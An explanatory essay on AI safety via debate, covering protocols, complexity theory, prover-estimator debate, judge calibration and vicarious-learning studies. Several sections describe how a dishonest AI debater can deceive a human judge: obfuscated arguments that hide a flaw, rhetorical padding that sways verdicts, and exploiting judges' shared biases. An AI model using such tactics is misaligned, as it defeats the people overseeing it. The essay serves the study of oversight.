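# What human judges learn from watching two AI systems argue

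## Debate as oversight, and how a judge's learning can be measured

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a person who knows less about the matter than either of them, reads the argument and picks a winner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists debate among the techniques worth studying, with the caution that it might not scale to superhuman systems. Since 2018, researchers have put debates before hundreds of human judges and have mostly counted how often the judge picks the right answer. Whether the judge also understands the question better afterwards is harder to measure.

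### Why supervision is getting harder

Companies train AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give several reasons why a person may fail to find an answer that exists. The person may be biased or lack specialist knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions also take more reasoning than anyone can do in the time available.

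Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. AI systems may produce more work than people can supervise even before the work becomes too difficult for them to judge. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, which means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can approve work without understanding it, and Bodkin and colleagues call such approval meaningless. They know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production,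 so the evidence about debate comes from theory and experiments.

### How a debate runs

Irving and Askell illustrate debate with a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, Bali wins. The traveller could not have listed every consideration in advance but can follow these two. Training would reward each debater for winning, and the hope is that the easiest way to win is to say true and useful things, because the opponent will try to expose anything else.

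Michael and colleagues ran debates using both people and the model GPT-4 as debaters. In their procedure, each question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each debater is randomly assigned one to defend. The judge first states how probable each answer seems. Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. In each round that follows, the judge comments, asks questions and restates the probabilities, and each debater replies in at most 750 characters. The judge decides when to stop, and the last stated probabilities are the verdict. The judge receives a small penalty for each extra round, which discourages long debates.

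In other experiments, the judge does less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write both sides of a debate, with three turns per side of at most 100 words each, and showed people the transcript. A judge who can ask about a confusing point is better placed to learn than one who can only read, so the format matters when interpreting the results.

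*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate as oversight from another use of "debate" in AI research, in which several models discuss a question among themselves and take a majority vote. That setup has no separate judge whose learning could be measured.

To measure what the opponent adds to debate, Michael and colleagues introduced a condition without one, called consultancy. The judge still sees two possible answers but talks to a single consultant, who must argue for an answer assigned at random. That answer is correct half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument per round. A judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time in either condition. Consultancy is a deliberate worst case of RLHF, since the consultant must sometimes argue for a falsehood. A real assistant may well be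 right more than half the time, so a result in which debate beats consultancy does not show that debate would beat an ordinary assistant.

All these experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, because, as Irving and Askell explain, nobody could otherwise check whether the debate found the truth. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual arrangement, known as sandwiching, in which researchers test whether a procedure can help a non-expert reach an expert's level. With an answer key, researchers can easily mark the judge's verdicts, but to find out what the judge understood, they have to write further questions.

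### A right verdict without understanding

Suppose two judges, Ines and Paul, read the same debate about whether ordinary road salt will clear ice at −25 °C. The first debater says it will if the council spreads enough. The second says it won't, because salt works by forming a brine with a lower freezing point than water, and with ordinary salt that freezing point never falls below about −21 °C, however much is spread. Both judges correctly side with the second debater, Ines because she followed the explanation of how salt works, and Paul because he noticed that the first debater dodged a question and the second quoted a road engineers' manual.

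Suppose we then ask Ines and Paul a question the debate didn't cover, such as whether a barrel of strong brine left outside overnight at −10 °C will have frozen by morning. Ines says no and can explain why, but Paul has to guess.

Paul may still feel that he understands road salt very well. Felt understanding is how well a person believes they understand something, measured by a rating or a statement of confidence. Tested understanding is what the person can do with the material afterwards, measured by questions they must answer unaided. Ines and Paul could give themselves the same rating but completely different answers to the barrel question. Paul's verdict is as good a training signal as hers this time, because dodging is the sort of thing a debate should expose, but he would have trouble judging a debater who never dodges.

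### Counting verdicts and changes of mind

A researcher could measure what Ines and Paul learned from the debate using verdict accuracy, change from an earlier answer, confidence, written reasons, a transfer test and a delayed test. These are listed roughly in order of how strongly a good result indicates understanding.

Verdict accuracy is the share of judges who pick the right answer. It cannot distinguish Ines from Paul, or either of them from someone who guessed correctly or already knew about road salt. Judges can also pick the right answer by noticing how the debaters behave instead of following the argument. Michael and colleagues hid each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who they were.

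Researchers can account for what judges already know by also asking for their answers before the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it, so the debate accounts for a gain of about seven points. This is a net gain. If 100 judges go from 63 right answers to 70, seven may have corrected a mistake, or 25 may have done so while 18 others switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers therefore need to count these harmful reversals separately.

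Style can also change a judge's mind. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models argue over who was guilty in detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches with a rhetorical device such as padding or needless jargon. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The researchers used the devices on both right and wrong sides, so the shift followed the style rather than the truth.

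### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

Many debate studies ask how sure the judge is of the verdict. This is usually the closest they come to measuring felt understanding, though the two can differ. Paul might be very sure of his verdict because of the manual, yet readily admit that he doesn't understand salt.

Confidence becomes more informative when researchers compare it with the results. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The Brier score puts confidence and correctness into one number, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

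$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *p* is the probability the judge gave to the chosen answer, and *y* is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives the chosen answer 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, whether the answers are right or wrong.

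Overconfidence worsens a judge's Brier score. A judge who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the average rises to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Saying 60% would have given 0.24. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, so a judge cannot expect to gain by exaggerating.

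Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges who had talked to a single consultant did worse than that, and debate judges did only slightly better. Both groups were overconfident.

Hoessly also warns against reading a low Brier score as proof of good calibration. A judge who says 80% and is right 95% of the time is badly underconfident but scores 0.07, while a judge who guesses, says 50% every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. Scores are comparable only between judges who faced the same kind of questions, since easy questions lower everyone's score. Carro and colleagues used a confidence scale on which 0 meant "not at all confident", but a person who picks the likelier of two answers should give it at least a 50% chance. Ratings on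 such a scale need converting before they can be used as probabilities.

### Reasons, new questions and the passage of time

Written reasons may help a researcher tell whether a judge followed the argument. Liu and colleagues invited their 369 judges to explain their verdicts, and 242 did. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who relied on factors such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may be more likely both to rely on physical evidence and to reach the right verdict. A judge can also copy the winner's best sentence without having followed it, and people often leave out what influenced them. When the researchers asked which side had the slanted style, only 30% identified it.

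An examiner who can ask follow-up questions is harder to satisfy. Bodkin and colleagues propose this kind of examination for staff at AI laboratories, who would have to explain their own projects to an auditor without AI help, much as in a thesis defence. A debate judge could take a similar one.

A transfer test asks new questions that nobody discussed but that depend on the same ideas, like the one about the barrel. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good verdict score can miss a fall in accuracy on new items, although the study used conversations with one chatbot, not debates. Its 67 participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. Participants then judged fresh items alone, and their accuracy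 on these fell by 15.3 points over four weeks. Everyone used the chatbot, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

Carro and colleagues ran the closest thing to a transfer test in a debate study. Some of their judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on another. For example, after reading a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges got 58.4% of these questions right. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is consistent with guessing. The test is also lenient, because a judge who has learned only that supersonic airliners really existed can work out which answer fits. A harder test would use questions that judges could not answer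 just by changing their opinion.

Measuring learning also requires a delay. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* explains that a test straight after training may pick up temporary effects, which fade over a gap of hours or days. The delay can reverse a result. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had some students read a passage in four study periods, while others read it in one and then tried three times to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who only read recalled more, 83% against 71%. A week later they recalled 40%, against 61% for the students who had practised recall. Those who only read had also been more confident that they would remember. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, review many such findings and conclude that people often mistake their performance during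 instruction for lasting learning.

A delayed test can also mislead, since a judge might recite the debate a week later and still be unable to solve the barrel problem. Asking new questions after the delay would reveal this. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* reports an experiment in which practising recall and rereading gave similar results at once, but practising recall gave better results after a week, apparently because it helped people learn the underlying rule. A poor result after a delay is harder to interpret, because the judge may have understood everything on the day and forgotten it since. That does no harm if the judge only had to give one verdict.

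### Learning by watching others

Educational researchers have long given such tests to people who only watch. Vicarious learning is learning by watching or overhearing others learn or discuss something, without taking part. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, cites the psychologist Albert Bandura's 1977 work for the idea and says its main advantage is that observers learn without suffering the consequences of the mistakes. One line of this research, which includes experiments with recorded tutorials, tests observers on a dialogue meant for somebody else. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who observe others in dialogue with a teacher can reach a deeper understanding than by studying alone, and that a beginner's questions may help them see what they had wanted to ask. The judge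 of a debate is in a similar position, except that one of the two debaters needs the judge to get the answer wrong, which a tutor never wants for a pupil.

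## What the theory of debate asks of the judge

The theory of debate relies on the honest debater to protect the judge from the one arguing for a wrong verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, base the method on a single claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

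In their version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually make one side defend a false answer because this is a stricter test. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to win should learn to be honest.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A complete argument about a hard question has many branches, because every reason has objections and every objection has replies, but a debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but if two strong programs play on from that position, the novice can count the final score. One game is evidence about the move because both programs were looking for the strongest replies.

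Some disputes can shrink by half at every exchange. One example is a calculation of 16 steps that starts from 7. Each step multiplies the current number by 3 and keeps the last two digits, so the first three steps give 21, 63 and 89. The correct result after 16 steps is 47. Alice claims it is 67, Bob says she is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one multiplication. At each exchange, Alice must state her number at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Bob must say which half contains the mistake.

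| Exchange | Steps in dispute | Alice's number at the midpoint | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 27, after step 8 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 07, after step 12 | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 43, after step 10 | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11–12 | 69, after step 11 | 11 |

After four exchanges, only step 11 is left, which Alice says turns 43 into 69. The judge multiplies 43 by 3, gets 129, and sees that the number should be 29, so Alice loses. She could have put her mistake at a different step, but a false result requires at least one wrong step, and Bob can narrow the dispute to it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one exchange, so a million steps would take about 20 exchanges.

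Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers up to a very large limit. Alice gives her count for the whole range and for each half, Bob picks the half she has miscounted, and they continue until one number remains. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and finally checks whether that number is prime.

Their main theorem extends this to a very large class of problems. It replaces the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a program can answer only the questions in the class P. If one adviser hands it a solution to check, it can deal with the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a sudoku. If Alice makes a statement *x* and Bob a reply *y*, Alice can win on question *q*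 when

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

In words, she has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. With more turns the formula grows longer, and when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponentially many steps. One example is how to play perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

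The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake in its small task. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Halving also requires a calculation with no randomness. In a simulation with random steps, a dishonest debater could choose the randomness so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable.

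### A justified verdict without understanding

At the end of the 16-step debate, the judge has checked only one step. The judge has good reason to reject 67 but hasn't learned that the answer is 47. If an experimenter changed the starting number to 9 and asked for the new result, the judge would have to do 16 multiplications or watch another debate.

If Alice had told the truth, the judge would have had weaker evidence for the verdict. Bob would have had to dispute a correct step, and Alice would have won once the judge checked it. But one correct step is poor evidence about the fifteen others. The judge could trust Alice's result only by believing that Bob wanted to find a mistake and was able to find one.

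*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might work in programming. One AI system, the programmer, writes a large change to some software, and another, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, the programmer traces through the function, and the dispute moves to a library that the function uses. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number and decide without having understood the program.

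A judge may not know what the disputed words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One debater, Alice, denies that the free functor is therefore unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows and rule against her. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and ask whether a debater could hide a flaw from such a judge. They also consider debates of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such debates are just as powerful, though people might judge them badly.

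The judge in their one experiment was a small image classifier, trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels and then left unchanged, so it could not learn during the debate. Two programs that saw the whole image each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits succeeded. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The classifier stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from the choice of pixels. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games, because the liar could adapt its lie to the pixels already showing.

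Human judges still need to understand the rules. In this kind of debate, one exposed falsehood should be enough to lose, whereas competitive debaters expect an opponent to answer all their points. A judge who forgives a false claim because another claim was moving would reward the wrong side. The judge must also have something to check, since nobody can usefully judge a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. If a conclusion depends on combining many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues think the judge may also have to understand how probabilities combine, and a debater may be unable to teach this during the debate.

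### How little the judge has to read

Later theory measures more exactly how much of the judge's attention a debate needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect to decide a question correctly. The debaters may write as much as they like, because only the bits the judge inspects count.

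Their method doesn't need repeated halving. Alice writes out every intermediate result at once, and Bob either accepts the calculation or names one place where it goes wrong. In the 16-step example, he would name step 11 and the judge would look only at the numbers before and after it. For a calculation made of *s* elementary logical operations, each with two inputs, the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

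bits. The logarithm is the cost of reading which operation Bob disputes, and the other three bits are its two inputs and its output. For about a million operations this comes to 23 bits. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the input needs at least log₂ *n* queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem that an efficient debate can settle, a number of queries proportional to log *n* is enough.

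These results again assume all-powerful debaters and an error-free judge. The number of bits also doesn't determine how long judging takes, because a person may spend a long time on one difficult yes-or-no question. The proof also requires the judge to consider only the disputed place. Readers of ordinary prose find this hard to do, as Liu and colleagues saw when rhetorical style influenced their judges' verdicts.

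A judge who reads less of a debate spends less time supervising but has fewer chances to learn from it. The mathematics doesn't model that learning anyway. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgment as an "oracle", a fixed function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible. The function gives the same answer to a question before and after the debate, so the theorems don't show whether a real judge would learn anything.

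### Flaws that nobody can find

In the 16-step example, Bob could work out the right number at every midpoint. Suppose instead he knows 67 is wrong, perhaps from a quick test on the final digits, but can't calculate the numbers at the midpoints. If the calculation has one bad step and Bob guesses at each halving, he will reach that step in one debate out of 16. In the other 15, the judge will check a correct step and side with Alice. With a million steps, Bob would succeed about once in a million debates.

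This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 after running debates between people. They had already found ways to deal with simpler tricks. For example, dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which wouldn't know what had been said since. But they had no remedy for a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate.

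A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. The honest debater presents such a test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without information about the factors that nobody can work out in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

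A judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof, and Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. They were more worried about physics, because they believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

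The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. Suppose an argument has 60 necessary steps, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The probability that every step is right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The judge would have to be extremely sure of each step to have much confidence in the conclusion.

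Barnes and Christiano trace the difficulty to the gap between how an expert knows something and what a layperson can check. An expert may be right to be 90% sure of a claim because of concepts and instincts learned from many cases. Rewriting that knowledge as small steps for a layperson can produce an enormous argument in which the expert's instincts no longer help to find mistakes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, whose own reasoning may be short even though the version a person could check is too long to write out. The debaters therefore explore only part of the long version, and a flaw in the rest can go unnoticed. A judge who had learned the expert's concepts might not need the long version, but the theory gives the debaters no reason to teach them.

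### Betting on where the doubt lies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper addresses this problem with prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she has the direction right. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims, and a human judges the last one.

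Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains very little. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess the false subclaim and would usually have lost.

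Bob could abuse this power by doubting everything. An honest Alice can still win if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where ρ measures how delicate the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn that majority, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. By comparison, an argument split into 16 subclaims that must all be true has a ρ of 16, and a 1% doubt about each could add up to a 16% doubt about the conclusion.

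In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument provably wins, and an honest estimator provably wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the original main theorem. The estimator's possible workload still grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover must split an argument into only a few parts at a time. The protocol also rejects a true argument if every way of breaking it down is unstable, because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

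Barnes and Christiano asked how the right side could win when nobody can find the mistake, and prover-estimator debate gives an answer under these conditions. But it does even less to explain the question to the judge, because Bob can defeat a bad argument by spreading his doubt across its parts, and the judge may never learn which part was false.

### What people have to get right

All these protocols eventually consult a person, and a debater who wins by exploiting that person's mistakes will learn to do it again. Irving and colleagues were already worried about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It improves the judgment of people who correct a bias when someone points it out, but worsens the judgment of people who enjoy hearing the bias confirmed,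 because the debaters will confirm it. They suspect debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but they call this only an intuition. The threshold could differ from one question to another, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

Their open questions are therefore about the judges: how well people judge without training, whether training helps, whether researchers can identify good judges without knowing the right answers, and whether someone who judges well in one field will do so in another. The last question matters most for oversight because debate is meant for questions on which nobody can check the judge. They hoped to find "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

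In an early trial, Irving and Askell had experts debate a question in theoretical computer science with a layperson as judge, and the judge chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed because debater and judge had hardly interacted. In the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. The halving argument works only if the judge understands from the start what the dispute is about.

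By 2025, researchers were trying to fit debate into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe, in which evidence or further claims support every claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". A follow-up, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), treats the human as a function *H* that may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and the debate procedure as a machine *M* that consults *H*. The safety argument has to assume that *M* is safe when it relies on *H*, including *H*'s mistakes.

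Those mistakes may be random or systematic. If a judge sometimes misreads a question, repeating it and using the most common answer can correct the error. But suppose most people believe enough road salt will melt ice at any temperature. Asking them again, or asking more people, will repeat the error. The procedure has to work despite these mistakes too, perhaps by avoiding questions that people reliably get wrong, but someone must first identify those questions.

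### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several judges might do better than one. The mathematical reason is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Who Reviews The Reviewers* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) applies to panels of reviewers. If the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more accurate. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, 11 do so about 75% of the time, and 101 about 98%. The judges don't have to learn anything for this to happen, and each member of the panel of 101 is still right only 60% of the time when asked alone.

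The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the verdict less accurate when each judge is wrong more often than right. Three judges who are each right only 40% of the time reach the right verdict 35.2% of the time. Independence matters just as much. If all possible judges are right on the same six questions out of ten and wrong on the other four, each is 60% accurate, and so is a jury of any size. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found this kind of dependence among AI judges. Taking five votes instead of one barely changed their accuracy, and mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

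Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges can make debate fail, and that diverse juries may help. Diversity helps only if the jurors make different mistakes. Ten people who all think that enough salt melts any ice will outvote one chemist, however much they differ in age or politics. If jurors make different mistakes, a debater who finds an argument that fools one of them still has to fool most of the others.

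## Experiments on overhearing a tutorial

People often understand an explanation less well when they overhear it than when it is given to them. In an experiment that the psychologists Schober and Clark published in 1989, 20 students worked in pairs, one telling the other how to arrange tangrams (figures made of simple geometric pieces), while 40 other students listened. *Learning by Watching Tutorial Videos* (Chen, 2022) reports that the listeners arranged the figures less accurately than the students who had taken part. A participant who is lost can ask which piece the speaker means, but an observer has to rely on someone else to ask.

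Stenning, McKendree and colleagues (1999), in *Vicarious Learning from Educational Dialogue*, argue that lessons are easier for an outsider to follow than ordinary conversation. Friends leave out whatever they assume the other knows, but a tutor and pupil expect misunderstandings and so spell out more of the steps. Stenning and colleagues distinguish exposition, which adds information that the listener must accept on the speaker's authority, from derivation, which draws conclusions from what both speakers already accept. If a tutor says that X is a prime number greater than 2 and so must be odd, an observer who knows what primes are can check the conclusion without trusting the tutor. The judge of a debate needs derivation even more, because the judge has no reason to take either debater's word.

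### Recorded lessons and recorded explanations

In *Vicarious learning from dialogue and discourse*, Cox and colleagues (1999) tested whether students could learn from a recording of someone else's lesson. The students, 54 undergraduates by Chen's account, were learning to draw syntax trees, which are branching diagrams of a sentence's grammar. One group read printed notes and then watched animations of trees that an earlier student had built with a tutor's help, along with the dialogue between the two. Another group watched the tutor build the trees and explain the steps. The remaining students watched animations without commentary, read only the notes, or took the tests without any teaching.

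Students who followed the lesson did as well as those who followed the tutor's explanation, although the student in the recording had often needed help. With only about 11 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. The researchers called the animations without commentary "surprisingly effective". However, Stenning and colleagues, who worked on the same project, write that either kind of commentary produced significantly better results than animations or notes alone. Both statements can be true if the animations helped a good deal and commentary helped more.

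Observers may also pick up ways of discussing a subject. Stenning and colleagues gave 36 students a section of an online master's course, and one group also saw clips of other people discussing the section's difficult concepts. Three days later, the students discussed the material online in twos and threes. A rater who did not know which students had seen the clips judged 82% of the clip group's statements relevant, compared with 68% of the other group's. When the conversation flagged, some students in the clip group suggested a game from the clips, in which one person picks a concept and describes it to another. Students in the other group started talking about football, holidays and Elvis. However, the clips also gave the first group more to talk about, and students can discuss a subject in the right way without understanding it.

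Driscoll, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Vicarious learning*, tried to find which part of a dialogue helps the listener. Instead of people, they used a computer-controlled tutor and pupil, who discussed topics in computer literacy. In the first experiment, 48 students heard some topics as a near-monologue, with one question per topic, and others as a dialogue in which the virtual pupil kept asking deep questions. Deep questions are about causes, processes or consequences, and often begin with "why", "how" or "what happens when". Afterwards, the students wrote more text, and more relevant content, about the topics they had heard as dialogue.

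The second experiment, with 96 students, varied what the pupil said. The pupil asked deep questions in one version, asked shallow questions in another, and only made comments in a third. In the fourth version, a monologue, the tutor spoke the comments. Only the dialogue with deep questions led students to write more than the monologue did, so adding a second voice was not enough. Chen's review describes a later experiment by members of the same team, with 140 undergraduates, which suggests that a second voice may not even be necessary. When the tutor in a monologue asked the same deep questions, listeners learned as much as from the dialogue.

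Writing down more of what a tutor said is a fairly weak sign of understanding, because a student can remember an explanation without being able to use it. The experiments on physics and diffusion used harder tests.

### Watching alone and watching in pairs

Michelene Chi, a psychologist who studies how people learn from tutoring, suspected that observers had done badly in some experiments because they had nothing to do. In a pilot study, her team asked observers to explain things aloud while a tutor taught someone else to assemble a radio kit. The observers did as well as the people being tutored.

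*Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively* (Chi and Roy, 2006) then reported a larger experiment on mechanics problems. An experienced physics instructor tutored ten students one at a time, and the researchers filmed the sessions. Ten pairs of other students each watched one of these tapes while trying to solve the same problems together. Ten more pairs worked on the problems with a textbook but no tape. The rest worked alone, with either a tape or the textbook. The scores below are for deep knowledge, adjusted for what each student knew beforehand.

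| How the students learned | Score |
|---|---|
| With the tutor | 62.1% |
| Watching a tape in pairs | 59.5% |
| Working in pairs with a textbook | 50.9% |
| Watching a tape alone | 43.5% |
| Studying a textbook alone | 41.1% |

The pairs who watched a tape did not differ significantly from the students in it, and both did significantly better than everyone else. Pairs with a textbook scored almost nine points lower, and students who watched the tape alone scored hardly better than those who studied alone, so neither the partner nor the tape explains the result by itself.

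Chi and Roy also divided the lone observers by how active they had been, based on how often they paused or rewound the tape, wrote on the blackboard and so on. The active ones scored 54.2% and the passive ones 37.7%. That comparison rests on very few people. Of the 70 students in the study, only 20 worked alone, some with a tape and some with a textbook, and the lone observers' overall score of 43.5% implies that only about a third of them were active. They also weren't assigned to be active, and a student who already follows most of a lesson may be more inclined to rewind the part that made no sense.

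Chi, Roy and Hausmann published the experiment in full as *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (2008). None of the pairs had watched the tutor explain the problems without a pupil, so the experiment did not show whether they needed a dialogue.

### Tutoring, dialogue and lecture compared

*Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring* (Muldner, Lam and Chi, 2014) added that comparison and changed the subject to diffusion, the process by which a drop of dye spreads through water. Each dye molecule moves at random, some go back the way they came, and the visible spread is the combined result. People often mistakenly imagine that the molecules head for the clear water, like a stream.

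*Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017) describes the first of the two studies in detail. Five tutors taught ten undergraduates individually and also recorded lectures on the same material with no pupil present. The tutoring sessions lasted 25 minutes on average and the lectures 21. Ten pairs of students watched a tutoring session, and another ten pairs watched a lecture. Every student first read two pages about diffusion and took a test. All the pairs had a workbook with seven problems, were told to agree on each answer, and could pause or rewind the video.

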